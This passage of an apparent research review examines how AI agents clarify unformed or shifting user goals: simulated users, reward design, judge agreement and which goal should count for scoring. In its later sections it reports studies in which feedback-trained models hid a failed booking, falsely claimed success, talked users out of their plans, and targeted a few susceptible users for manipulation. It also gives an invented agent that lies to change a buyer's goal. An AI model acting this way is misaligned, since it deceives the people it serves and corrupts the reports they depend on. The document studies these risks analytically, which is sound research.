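| Qwen, SFT and DPO | 44.0 / 33.4 | 47.5 / 36.4 | 42.6 / 38.7 |
| Qwen, all three stages | 45.2 / 33.7 | 48.2 / 35.5 | 48.7 / 38.6 |

The discovery score counts only requirements that some models uncovered and others did not. A score of 38% therefore does not mean that the user discovered 38% of the goal, and adding another model to the comparison could change the other models' scores.

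CollabLLM did worse than the untrained Llama model on both measures in all three tasks. The differences are only about one to three points, so any one of them could be noise, but all are in the same direction. Training to draw out goals that users had already formed did not help here, where the goals were still unformed. CollabLLM also scored below the untrained model on another 50 goals from unfamiliar tasks, such as travel plans and web pages, although it had the best score on the ten that involved code for charts.

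Prompting the models to support discovery lowered Llama's discovery score on drawings from 45.6% to 40.0% but raised Qwen's on creative writing from 35.2% to 39.0%. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that, when prompted, Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user could not answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. This is plausible, but Qwen's score barely rose on technical writing and did not rise on drawings, and the two models differ in other ways. A better test would be to instruct one model to ask open questions in one run and to offer options in another.

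With the full training, Qwen's discovery scores were 1.7 to 6.9 points higher than the prompted version's. Llama gained 4.2 points on creative writing and 6.0 on drawings over the untrained version, but did not improve on technical writing. Qwen also used fewer tokens, about 2,050 per creative-writing conversation compared with 3,010 for the prompted version. The number of turns was fixed, so "shorter conversations" here means shorter replies.

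Offering options at every turn did not work either. In creative writing, the untrained Qwen model offered a single draft at every turn in 91% of all runs of three consecutive turns. After imitation training alone, the model often asked questions or offered several options three turns in a row. These two versions had nearly the same discovery score, around 35%, while the versions that mixed both kinds of turn reached 39% to 45%. In one conversation about a fugitive who is secretly the head of the company, the untrained model kept making small changes to the same story. The trained model offered three different directions, and the simulated user discovered that it wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

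Helping the user discover more did not always lead to a better result. In creative writing, the Llama version with the highest discovery score (42.4%) satisfied fewer requirements in the final draft than the untrained model (28.4% versus 30.0%).

The models were trained and tested with the same simulator, so they might have learned patterns specific to it. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the language model behind the simulated user, let the user attend to all the trees at once, and tripled the weight of near misses. The trained Llama model kept a lead of 2.8 to 4.4 points each time. All these variations keep the rule that a user cannot state a requirement they have not yet discovered, so they do not test whether the rule holds for real people.

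The trained Llama model also did well on tests with fixed goals. In an editing test modelled on CollabLLM's own evaluation, where the simulated user has a complete target article in mind, its documents overlapped with the target more (0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those of the untrained model (0.239) or CollabLLM (0.214). Learning to help with unformed goals seems to have helped with formed ones too, while CollabLLM's training on formed goals did not help with unformed ones. But CollabLLM scored below the untrained model even on this editing test, so it may not represent models that are good at asking questions. On ambiguous factual questions, CollabLLM did beat the untrained model, by 0.197 to 0.174, and the DiscoverLLM version scored slightly higher, at 0.202.

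### Studies with people

Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen: untrained, prompted or trained. They did not include CollabLLM in this test. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the model and rated the experience from 1 to 10. The share who gave a rating of 8 or higher was 84% with the trained model, 80% with the untrained one and 72% with the prompted one. If the groups were of equal size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between the trained and untrained models.

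The participants' comments are more informative about unformed goals. People who used the prompted model said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", but also that it wasted time before starting to write. Some users of the trained model felt it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming. The study did not record how definite each person's goal was at the start, so we can't tell whether the trained model was most helpful to people with the least definite goals.

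Questions can also affect how closely people examine the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions, each offering two options with an advantage and a drawback. The lock task left open whether people preferred to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. Some of the recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task.

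The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing the recommendation, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted it as it was, even when it broke a requirement. They were more likely to accept such an error if a question had covered that part of the decision. Their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given, so they may have checked less partly because the recommendations fit better.

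If people work out part of what they want by examining a draft, those who examine it less may not work out all of what they want. Zheng and colleagues did not measure this, but their results make it plausible even for questions with concrete options.

A shopping study in *Beyond expert users* (2026) let people show that they weren't ready to answer a question. Participants imagined buying a sweater and considered ten features, such as neckline and material. For each, they could state a preference, ask to see examples first, or say that they didn't care. Those who asked for examples then had another chance to answer, and the study took any written preference as evidence that they had formed one. That reading may be too generous, because someone who had always wanted a crew neck but didn't know the term would give the same response.

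Neither the writing study nor the recommendation study compared open questions with drafts or sets of options on the same task. The claim that options help people more than open questions therefore rests mainly on the simulation and the older research on choice and design.

### A tree planted in advance

DiscoverLLM gives its simulated user a fixed tree of wishes, derived from a finished work. A real reader might like a poem about a dog so much that they decide to keep the dog, but a simulated user whose tree specifies a cat will keep hinting at another pet until a cat turns up. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of intents, not their construction. The simulated user's goal is closer to a revealed goal that the user can't put into words than to a fully formed goal. The casino players would not fit into such a tree, because it would have to specify in advance which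 bet they preferred.

A check with 38 people supports the trees' order, from general requirements to specific ones. They judged that 86% of the sampled pairs of general and specific requirements concerned the same aspect of the work, and that in 85% of those the second was meaningfully more specific. This doesn't show that people discover what they want in that order.

The simulated user also never abandons a requirement once it is discovered, so *I*ₜ can only grow. To see whether this is realistic, Kim and colleagues looked for reversals in the 75 conversations with people and found them in four. In one, the user switched from free verse to rhyme. There may have been more, because people checked only the cases that a language model had flagged. Kim and colleagues also didn't count users who asked for one of the offered directions and then another, because they considered this only browsing.

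Reversals may be more common in longer or more serious work. Dorst and Cross recorded a designer who, in one session, expanded his task from a bin to a whole system for removing litter from the train, reduced it again, and gave up a plan to build the bin into a seat. An agent trained with DiscoverLLM gets no practice at dropping a requirement that the user has come to reject, and failing to do so caused some of the errors in the tests with announced changes.

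### Which claims about questions still hold

The claim that agents do better when they can ask questions does not hold for open questions about something the user has yet to decide. DiscoverLLM's rules for its simulated user make such questions fail, so its scores show how much these questions would hurt performance if real users behaved the same way. The studies of choice and design make it likely that people sometimes do, but how often has not been measured.

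The narrower claim that agents should ask about specific possibilities still holds. The simulator treats mentioning a cat and showing a poem about one as equally helpful. That is reasonable for a concrete detail, but for tone, a user will probably learn more from a sample paragraph than from the words "emotionally restrained", which leave the user to imagine the result.

The advice against answering too early also needs to change. Laban and Hayashi found that when users gradually revealed a fixed goal, models lost accuracy by giving complete answers too soon and holding on to their assumptions. But a user who is still forming a goal may need an early draft to react to. Both can be true if the harm comes from holding on to the first draft. The untrained Qwen model made that mistake with the fugitive story, giving the user something to react to and then hardly changing it.

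In *LHAW*, the agent could rely on every answer. A user who does not yet know what they want may answer with a first guess that depends on how the agent asked. If such a user says "formal" when asked about an essay's tone, the agent would do better to write one formal paragraph and check the user's reaction before writing the rest.

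## Whether simulated users and automatic judges stay reliable

A rule in DiscoverLLM's program prevents its simulated user from answering an open question about something the user hasn't yet discovered. Every simulated user needs some rule about what to reveal and when, and the choice of rule affects which questions score well. An agent's score for asking questions therefore depends on the simulated user it is paired with, and often on the judge too.

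### Which questions the answering rule rewards

Suppose the man ordering a birthday cake has given only the day and has not yet mentioned the flavour, the number of guests or the ban on nuts. One agent asks three times whether there is anything else it should know. Another asks about allergies, then the number of guests, then the colour of the icing.

| The simulated user's rule | "Anything else?" three times | Three specific questions |
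|---|---|---|
| Treat a vague question as a cue to reveal the next detail | 3 of 3 details | 2 of 3 details |
| Reveal a detail only if the question is about it | 0 of 3 details | 2 of 3 details |

The agents ask the same questions in both rows, but the better agent in one row is the worse one in the other.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, ran into this problem in τ-bench. They added a small model, the clarifier, which decides after each tool call whether to ask the customer something. Its reward in training is

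reward = log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*),

where *G* is the customer's hidden goal written out in words, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* the answer. (Both terms are averages per token, so long goals don't count for more.) A question earns a positive reward if the answer makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimate.

In one task, a customer named Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. A question about the payment method leads her to mention the gift card and scores 0.65. A question about whether she still wants the exchange scores −0.05 because she only repeats herself.

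Deng and colleagues first trained the clarifier with τ-bench's usual simulated customer, and it soon learned to keep asking whether the customer had any additional information. The usual customer is cooperative and responds by revealing the next part of the goal, so this vague question earned a high reward every time. They then trained the clarifier with a stricter customer, which answers such questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and tested it with the usual one.

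The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 for the untrained version. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was 17.8% with the trained clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 15.4% with no questions. These gaps amount to only a few of the 165 test tasks, but the trained clarifier also improved the average success rate of each of the four other agents tested, so it probably helps. Repeating the tests with the strict customer would show how much of the benefit depends on the customer being cooperative.

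Other benchmarks also set strict rules for the simulated user. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, whose simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when asked a question that matches it in meaning, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, replaces the language model that plays the user with a fixed script based on what human annotators identified as the user's intent. This makes the comparison between agents fairer, since none can get an unusually helpful user by luck. But a script can only contain reactions its writers foresaw, so it works much better for a goal the user already has and reveals than for one the user forms after seeing the agent's suggestions.

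Strict rules of this kind are appropriate only if a question never needs repeating. If the user's goal can change, asking again is one of the few ways to find out whether it has, as in the desk-lamp conversation from Drift-Bench++. VagueBench's simulated user would deflect a repeated question, and the clarifier's reward slightly penalises asking Lopez whether she still wants the exchange.

The mathematics of that reward depends on a fixed goal as well. By Bayes' theorem, Deng and colleagues rewrite it (leaving out the averaging) as

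reward = log [P(*A* | *G*, *Q*, *x*) / P(*A* | *Q*, *x*)],

which compares how likely the answer is from a customer with goal *G* and from customers in general. One step in the derivation replaces P(*G* | *x*, *Q*) with P(*G* | *x*), on the grounds that "the user's intent is fixed before the question is asked". Suppose the clarifier asks Lopez to confirm the size, and she says that she would now prefer a 9. This answer is less likely from someone who wants a 10 than from customers in general, so the ratio is below 1 and the reward is negative. Training would discourage the very question that uncovered the change.

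Updating *G* whenever the customer changes her mind would fix the reward in this case. But the derivation still wouldn't hold for users like those in Drift-Bench++, who can change their minds because of a question.

### What a poor simulated user teaches

A simulated user can also follow a sensible rule badly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial reports and to ask for clarification when necessary. One question is about "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019. The simulated user has the intended year and should give only that year when the model asks for it.

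Three different language models simulated the user in the training runs, each given the same information about what the user meant. The answer score in the last column measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Simulated user | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 26% | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 22% | 0.752 |
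| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 13% | 0.536 |

The model asked about only half as many ambiguous questions with the weakest simulated user. Li and colleagues checked eight ambiguous cases by hand and found that the 7B user's replies fitted the intended meaning in all eight, but the 3B user's in only one. For example, when the model asked which expense the user meant, the 3B user named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A good question followed by a wrong answer receives little or no reward, so the model learned to ask less, even when the question was clear.

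The drop in asking must come from the training, because the model decides whether to ask its first question before the user has replied. The fall in the answer score could also come from bad replies during the test, if the same simulated user took part. Each row reports a single training run, so the small gap between GPT-4o and the 7B user is weak evidence of a real difference, but a drop of 41 points is probably too large to be chance.

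This result also suggests a risk in training agents on changing goals. If a user changes her mind but the reward is still based on her old goal, her truthful answer to an agent's question looks like a confused one, because it doesn't match that goal. An agent trained this way might learn that asking questions doesn't increase its reward.

### How much each answer gives away

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) checked how generous their simulated user was in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Their assistant, Qwen3-8B, writes descriptions for an image generator. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. One request was for a yellow caution sign but left out the black horse and buggy on it. In the main condition, the assistant could ask exactly as many questions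 as there were removed details.

The untrained assistant's final descriptions contained 28% of the hidden details, and the trained assistant's contained 78%. When the assistants asked no questions, the figures were 15% and 14%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the conversation. The trained assistant may have done better because it chose better questions or because its phrasing drew more details from the simulated user, which was instructed to answer one detail at a time.

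To find out, Pranav M R and colleagues had a language model examine all 667 answers that the trained assistant received on the test images. The answers contained 1.06 hidden details on average, and 31% contained two or more. The assistant had asked specifically for 18% of these details. For another 81%, it had asked only about the topic, for example by asking about the sign without mentioning the horse, and the simulated user volunteered the remaining 1%.

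Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the assistant mostly recovered details by asking for them, and the low share of volunteered details supports this. But the simulated user clearly didn't follow the instruction to give one detail at a time, and a single broad question could bring in several. The examination didn't cover the untrained assistant, so it can't show how much of the 50-point improvement came from answers that gave more details.

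The extra details may not have added much. The 667 answers contained about 707 hidden details, but there were only 667 different details to find, so at least 40 were repeats. A second assistant, trained with simulated users who could stop answering at any time, got only 0.74 details per answer but still recovered 76% of the hidden details in the same test. The number of details per answer is therefore a useful check on the simulated user but a poor measure of how much the assistant learns.

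The same language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played the user, judged the final descriptions and examined the answers. If it misinterprets a photograph's description, it may make the same mistake in all three roles, and the results would look consistent even though they were wrong. Repeating the check with a different model, or having people check a sample of the answers, would make the figures more convincing.

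### Simulated users and people

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the trained and untrained assistants with 76 people. Each participant tried to recreate six photographs, three with each assistant, and could stop answering questions at any point. An automatic measure scored how similar the participant's first request and the assistant's final description each were to a full description of the photograph. Similarity rose over the conversation by an average of 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one. By this measure, the assistant that did better in simulation also did better with people.

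The simulated user predicted people's patience less well. Its impatient version stops at a random point, regardless of the questions' quality, whereas people answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, which may have put people off.

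The photograph stayed on the screen throughout, so participants had a fixed target to describe. The study is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real people explain such a target, but it didn't test people whose idea of the picture changes as they talk. The participants' early stopping could matter more in that case, because an agent that gets three answers instead of five has fewer chances to notice a change.

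Simulated users also write differently from people. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared it with GPT-4o, which they had only instructed to act like a user.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
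| A detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (score from 0 to 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Staying in the role of the user | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 71% | 95% | – |

Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulated user stays in its role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant responded by asking the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. An agent that asks such a user for help may therefore get help from a model acting as a second assistant.

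The last row of the table comes from 2,000 conversations in which the user asks a factual question, such as who sang the song "I'm a Nut". The assistant says it isn't sure and suggests something else, such as reading about unusual musical instruments. Another copy of GPT-4o then judges whether the user keeps to the original question. If the user accepts the suggestion, that counts as a failure.

Naous and colleagues argue that a user should maintain "a certain stubbornness" about their goal. A fixed-intent benchmark needs this stubbornness because its answer key is wrong once the user drifts from the planted goal. But the table has no figure for people on this measure, so it doesn't show that 95% is more realistic than 71%. A real person might well give up on the song and read about the instruments, which would be a switched task.

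In a benchmark with changing goals, a simulated user can go wrong by sticking to a goal it should have changed or by changing one it should have kept. The audit of simulated messages in IntentFlux mainly checks for the first error. Naous and colleagues' test checks for the second, but only for users whose goal is never supposed to change. A benchmark like Drift-Bench++ could check for both by offering the same suggestion to two simulated users, one told to accept it and one told to refuse.

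A more lifelike simulated user can also make the planted goal less accurate. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 65 maths and programming tasks in conversation with each simulated user, repeating each task ten times with UserLM-8b. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic because UserLM-8b varies its wording and pace more, as people do.

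Part of the drop may have other causes. UserLM-8b disclosed about 76% of the information in the planted goal, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes had less information. UserLM-8b also often added demands, which GPT-4o rarely did. One demand was that a function be named "rabbit", and another was that the assistant not use Python's built-in functions for finding a minimum or maximum.

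Each of these demands changes the goal but not the tests used for scoring. Tests written only for the original task give no credit for avoiding the built-in functions, and could fail a correct function because the user had asked for a different name. The more freely a simulated user behaves, the more often scoring depends on working out what the user ended up wanting. Naous and colleagues tested only one assistant in these conversations, so their results don't show whether a more lifelike user would change the ranking of agents.

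### What the judge knows

A program can compare two databases, but benchmarks use judges for decisions a program can't easily make, such as whether a description implies that a sign is weathered or whether a question was worth asking. The difficulty of these decisions depends on what information the judge has about the user's goal.

| What the judge has | What it can grade | What it has to work out |
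|---|---|---|
| The planted goal and a record of every change | The result and each step along the way | Whether an action or text meets a known requirement |
| The final goal only | The result | The same, but it can't tell whether an earlier action was right at the time |
| The transcript only | The result and each step, if it reads the user correctly | What the user wanted, whether that changed, and when |

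The judge in the photograph study had access to the planted goal, and its job was especially simple. It received the assistant's description and one question at a time, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?", and answered yes or no. In the IntentFlux delivery and travel tests, the judge scored the agent against the user's final requirements. The two language models that labelled the company's sessions in *Beyond Oracle Communication* had to infer the users' goals from what the users wrote.

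If the goal never changes, the planted goal and the final goal are the same, so the first two rows describe the same job. A judge that sees only a transcript still has to work out what the user wanted, but not when they wanted it. Evidence that judges are reliable with fixed goals therefore covers only part of what they have to do when goals change.

### Agreement when the goal is fixed

Researchers often report agreement between judges as kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

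κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.81 means they agree on 90.5% of all cases.

For VagueBench, a language model listed the goals and details in each complete request from a real user in two separate runs, and another model settled the disagreements. Zhang, Bao and colleagues compared these labels with human annotators' labels and found a kappa of at least 0.81. In ClarEval, three software engineers reached a kappa of 0.82 when deciding which of the ambiguous tasks to keep. Both values are high, but they measure agreement on written tasks, which a reader can take in all at once. Laban and Hayashi's check covered whole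 conversations, but only ones with a fixed goal and mostly without a judge.

Judging the quality of a question may be harder than identifying the user's goal. Deng and colleagues trained another version of their clarifier, using a language model's ranking of the candidate questions instead of the information reward. On the retail tasks, both versions led to a success rate of 18.3%. On the airline tasks, which neither version had seen in training, the success rate was 8.0% with the version trained on the ranking, 17.3% with the version trained on the information reward, and 14.3% without a clarifier.

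One explanation is that the judge preferred questions that sounded relevant over questions that would get useful answers. But with 50 airline tasks, 8.0% is four successes and 14.3% is about seven, so there is only weak evidence that the judge's preferences hurt performance. The experiment also doesn't show how often the judge agreed with people, who might have preferred the same questions.

### Two verdicts on one conversation

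An invented example shows what a changing goal adds to the judge's job. Priya asks an agent to book a train.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Priya asks for the cheapest train to Edinburgh on Friday. |
| 9:01 | The agent tells her that the cheapest is the 6:15, at £38. |
| 9:02 | She replies that this is very early and mentions that her meeting has moved to the afternoon. |
| 9:03 | The agent buys a ticket for the 6:15, which is non-refundable. |
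| 9:04 | She writes that she wants the ten o'clock train, even though it costs £61. |
| 9:05 | The agent buys a ticket for the ten o'clock. |

One judge labels 9:02 as the time Priya changed her goal, treating her mention of the afternoon meeting as her way of saying that she no longer needed such an early train. On this reading, the agent bought the first ticket to meet a requirement she had already dropped, wasted £38, and responded to the change only after a second message.

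Another judge dates the change to 9:04, since Priya had not withdrawn her request for the cheapest train before then. People often complain about an early train but take it anyway because it's cheap. On this reading, the agent followed her current instruction and adjusted as soon as she gave a new one. The judge might still fault the agent for not checking before it bought a non-refundable ticket, but that is a different mistake from following an outdated goal.

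Both judges read the conversation carefully and agree that Priya ended up wanting the ten o'clock train. If they graded only whether she had the right ticket, both would pass the agent. They disagree about whether it acted on an outdated requirement and how quickly it adjusted. A stricter check of the result would make them disagree again, because they would have to decide whether the unused £38 ticket counts against the agent.

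If Priya were a simulated user, the program simulating her would record when her goal changed. Suppose it changed at 9:01, right after she read the agent's message. A judge with this record would know that she no longer wanted the 6:15 when the agent bought it. But if she had replied only "OK, thanks" at 9:02, the record would still put the change at 9:01, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for missing a change she hadn't mentioned.

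Automatic judging therefore requires both the time when the goal changed and the time when the user first gave the agent enough evidence of the change. The program can record exactly when the goal changed. When the evidence became sufficient depends on how a reasonable person would read Priya's remark about the meeting, so people could disagree about it even with a complete record.

High overall agreement between judges can hide frequent disagreement about conversations in which it is hard to tell when the user's goal changed. Suppose two judges grade 100 conversations, including 10 of this kind. If they agree on the other 90 and on 5 of these 10, their overall agreement is 95%, but their agreement on the 10 hard conversations is only 50%. Researchers would need to report agreement for the two groups separately.

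None of the agreement figures above comes from conversations in which the user changed their mind, so they don't show whether judges are as reliable there. To test this directly, researchers could ask several people to read the same conversations, mark the message where the agent should have noticed each change, and grade the agent. Agreement among these people would show how much consistency to expect from an automatic judge. The researchers could then give one group of automatic judges the transcript and a record of the user's goals, give another group only the transcript, and compare both groups' grades with the people's. If the judges with the record did much better, the main difficulty would be working out the user's goals from the transcript. If both groups did equally badly, the difficulty would be deciding what the agent should have done once it had evidence of the change.

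## Which goal counts when the agent helped to change it

Even a judge with a complete record of Priya's goals would have to know which one her ticket should match. Most of the tests with changing goals grade the agent's last answer against the user's last goal. This seems obvious when the agent has no part in the user's changes. But an agent can cause a change, for example by showing the user something new, leaving out a drawback or arguing. Grading against the last goal then gives the agent credit for meeting a goal it influenced.

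Outcome-match scoring needs a specified goal, so if the user's goal can change, the designers have to choose which version to use. They could use the user's goal at the start, at each moment, or at the end, or the goal the user would endorse on reflection. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out how an agent would behave if it maximised its score under each of these options and several others.

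### A rating for every state of mind

Researchers often model an agent's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function assigns a reward to that step. The agent tries to get the highest total reward.

Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, replaces the single reward function with one for each state of mind (θ) the person could be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person rates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world.

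Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at step *t* and *a*ₜ the agent's action. R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ) is the rating that a person in state θ would give to that step. Someone can rate a step from a state of mind they weren't in at the time, as people do when they regret a purchase. For a conversation of *n* steps, the four rules add up these ratings from *t* = 0 to *t* = *n* − 1:

| Goal that counts | Total score |
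|---|---|
| First goal | Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀) |
| Current goal | Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ) |
| Last goal | Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₙ) |
| Goal endorsed on reflection | Σ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θᵣ) |

The formulas differ only in θ. The last one uses θᵣ, a state of mind that someone has chosen as the right one to judge from, though the user may never be in it.

### Three agents and a laptop

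An invented example shows how much an agent's score depends on which goal counts. Marta asks for a laptop for email and spreadsheets and wants to spend at most £700. The shop has a basic model at £650 and a powerful one at £1,200. Each agent makes two recommendations and then buys a laptop. Each of these three actions scores 1 if the laptop fits the goal that counts and 0 otherwise.

In two of the conversations, Marta hears after the first recommendation that she has a place on a video-editing course. She now wants a laptop that can edit video and raises her limit to £1,300. The responsive agent first recommends the basic model, then switches to the powerful one. The stubborn agent recommends the basic model both times and buys it.

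There is no course in the remaining conversation. The persuader recommends the powerful model from the start and falsely tells Marta that basic laptops become unusable within a year. She believes this and asks for the powerful model. The agent recommends it again and buys it.

| Goal that counts | Responsive agent | Stubborn agent | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Current goal | 3 | 1 | 2 |
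| Last goal | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Goal endorsed on reflection | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader ranks first when Marta's last goal counts. The responsive agent loses a point under that rule because its first recommendation, though right at the time, doesn't fit what she wanted later. The persuader loses no points because from the start it recommended the laptop she ended up wanting.

The bottom row gives the most sensible result, but only because the example assumes that Marta would stand by her choice of laptop for the course and would go back to the basic model if she knew the warning was false.

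Benchmarks often score only the final result, which here is the purchase. When they do, the responsive agent and the persuader each get 1 point under both the last-goal and current-goal rules.

Combining the rules doesn't break this tie. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should decide by weighing the values of their past, present and future selves, an idea that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) relates to AI assistants. With equal weights on the first, current and last goals, the responsive agent scores 2 points over all three actions and the persuader scores 1.67. On the purchase alone, however, they tie under any weights, because both served a buyer who first wanted the basic laptop and later the powerful one, and both bought her the powerful one.

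### When persuasion pays

The persuader's perfect score is not yet a reason for an agent to persuade anyone, because without the course, an agent that simply recommended and bought the basic laptop would also have scored 3, whichever goal counted.

An agent can score higher by persuading the user to change goals when the original goal is hard to meet. Suppose the basic model is sold out. An agent that tells Marta so and buys nothing scores 0 under every rule. The persuader still scores 3 if the last goal counts and 2 if the current goal counts.

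A benchmark score creates an incentive only if developers train agents to raise it or use it to choose between agents. But some common training methods already work in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues compare last-goal scoring to the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a response after reading it, by which time it may have influenced them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this kind of persuasion. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and it learned not to mention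 it. It sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded and sometimes acted as if it hadn't tried yet. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" If the user no longer wants to travel, the missing booking is no longer a failure.

In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead gave it better ratings later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. Their experiments show that training can produce such strategies when the feedback rewards them, but not how often real users would give that feedback.

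Testing an agent on typical users might not reveal the problem. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of them were susceptible. It identified the susceptible users from hints in their background and behaved appropriately with the rest. Its average score across all users would barely reflect how it treated those few.

### Why no rule works everywhere

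Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules, including the four above, and conclude that all of them "either err towards causing undesirable AI influence, or are overly risk-averse". They support this with small invented examples. In one, an agent can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing. Bob rates each action differently depending on his state of mind:

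| Bob's state of mind | Agent shows conspiracy theories | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Not a believer | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Bob starts as a non-believer. If the agent does nothing for three steps, it scores 30 whether his first, current or last goal counts. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it scores −300 by his first goal, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by his current goal, and 300 by his last. An agent that maximises its score by his current or last goal would therefore turn him into a believer. By his last goal, showing him the theories scores higher than doing nothing after just one step.

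Scoring by the first goal protects Bob here, but it would also keep him a believer if he already was one when scoring began. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports a related problem in a simulated population, where people were worse off overall the more strongly the AI held on to their past preferences. Updating the AI's model of its users faster might offset part of this loss.

Using the first goal doesn't always prevent unwanted influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that maximises his first goal would push him into poetry and keep him there, although his later self rates every step at −10.

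Another of the eight rules scores the agent by the goals the person would have had without it. In the laptop example, this gives the responsive agent 3 points, the stubborn agent 1 and the persuader 0, which is probably the order most people would choose. But the man who discovered he wanted tarts would still have wanted a cake if the agent hadn't shown him photographs. The rule would count the tarts as a mistake, so it fails for the users who need help to form a goal.

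The most cautious rule accepts an agent's behaviour only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. In any state of mind, Taylor would rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule allows the agent only to do nothing. It could also stop the agent from buying Marta either laptop, if she would rather have none than pay £1,200 for email and, after joining the course, would rather have none than one that can't edit video.

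The conclusion about the eight rules is that each goes wrong somewhere, which one example per rule is enough to prove. It does not imply that they all go wrong equally often. Carroll and colleagues judged that maximising the current goal led to clearly undesirable behaviour in one of their five main examples, and that maximising the last goal did so in two, though they present these judgements as open to dispute.

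One of those examples suggests that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her, but once it has pushed her to exercise, she is glad it did. Her ratings are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to push Diana and the other agent to leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike.

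Kanwal and Tran (2026) respond in *Constructive Alignment* that the most cautious rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They suggest limiting how AI systems may influence people's preferences, since the systems influence them anyway. A system could try to improve a person's well-being only within set limits, such as a limit on how much conflict it creates between the person's short-term wants and long-term values.

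One of these limits caps how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back, but Kanwal and Tran measure this from the person's final state of mind. Marta still believes the false warning at the end, so she has no regrets and the persuader stays within the limit. Ruling out this kind of persuasion would require a separate limit on manipulation, and someone would have to decide how much influence that limit allows. Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a mathematical sketch, so there is no evidence yet of how well such limits work.

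### The case for the last goal

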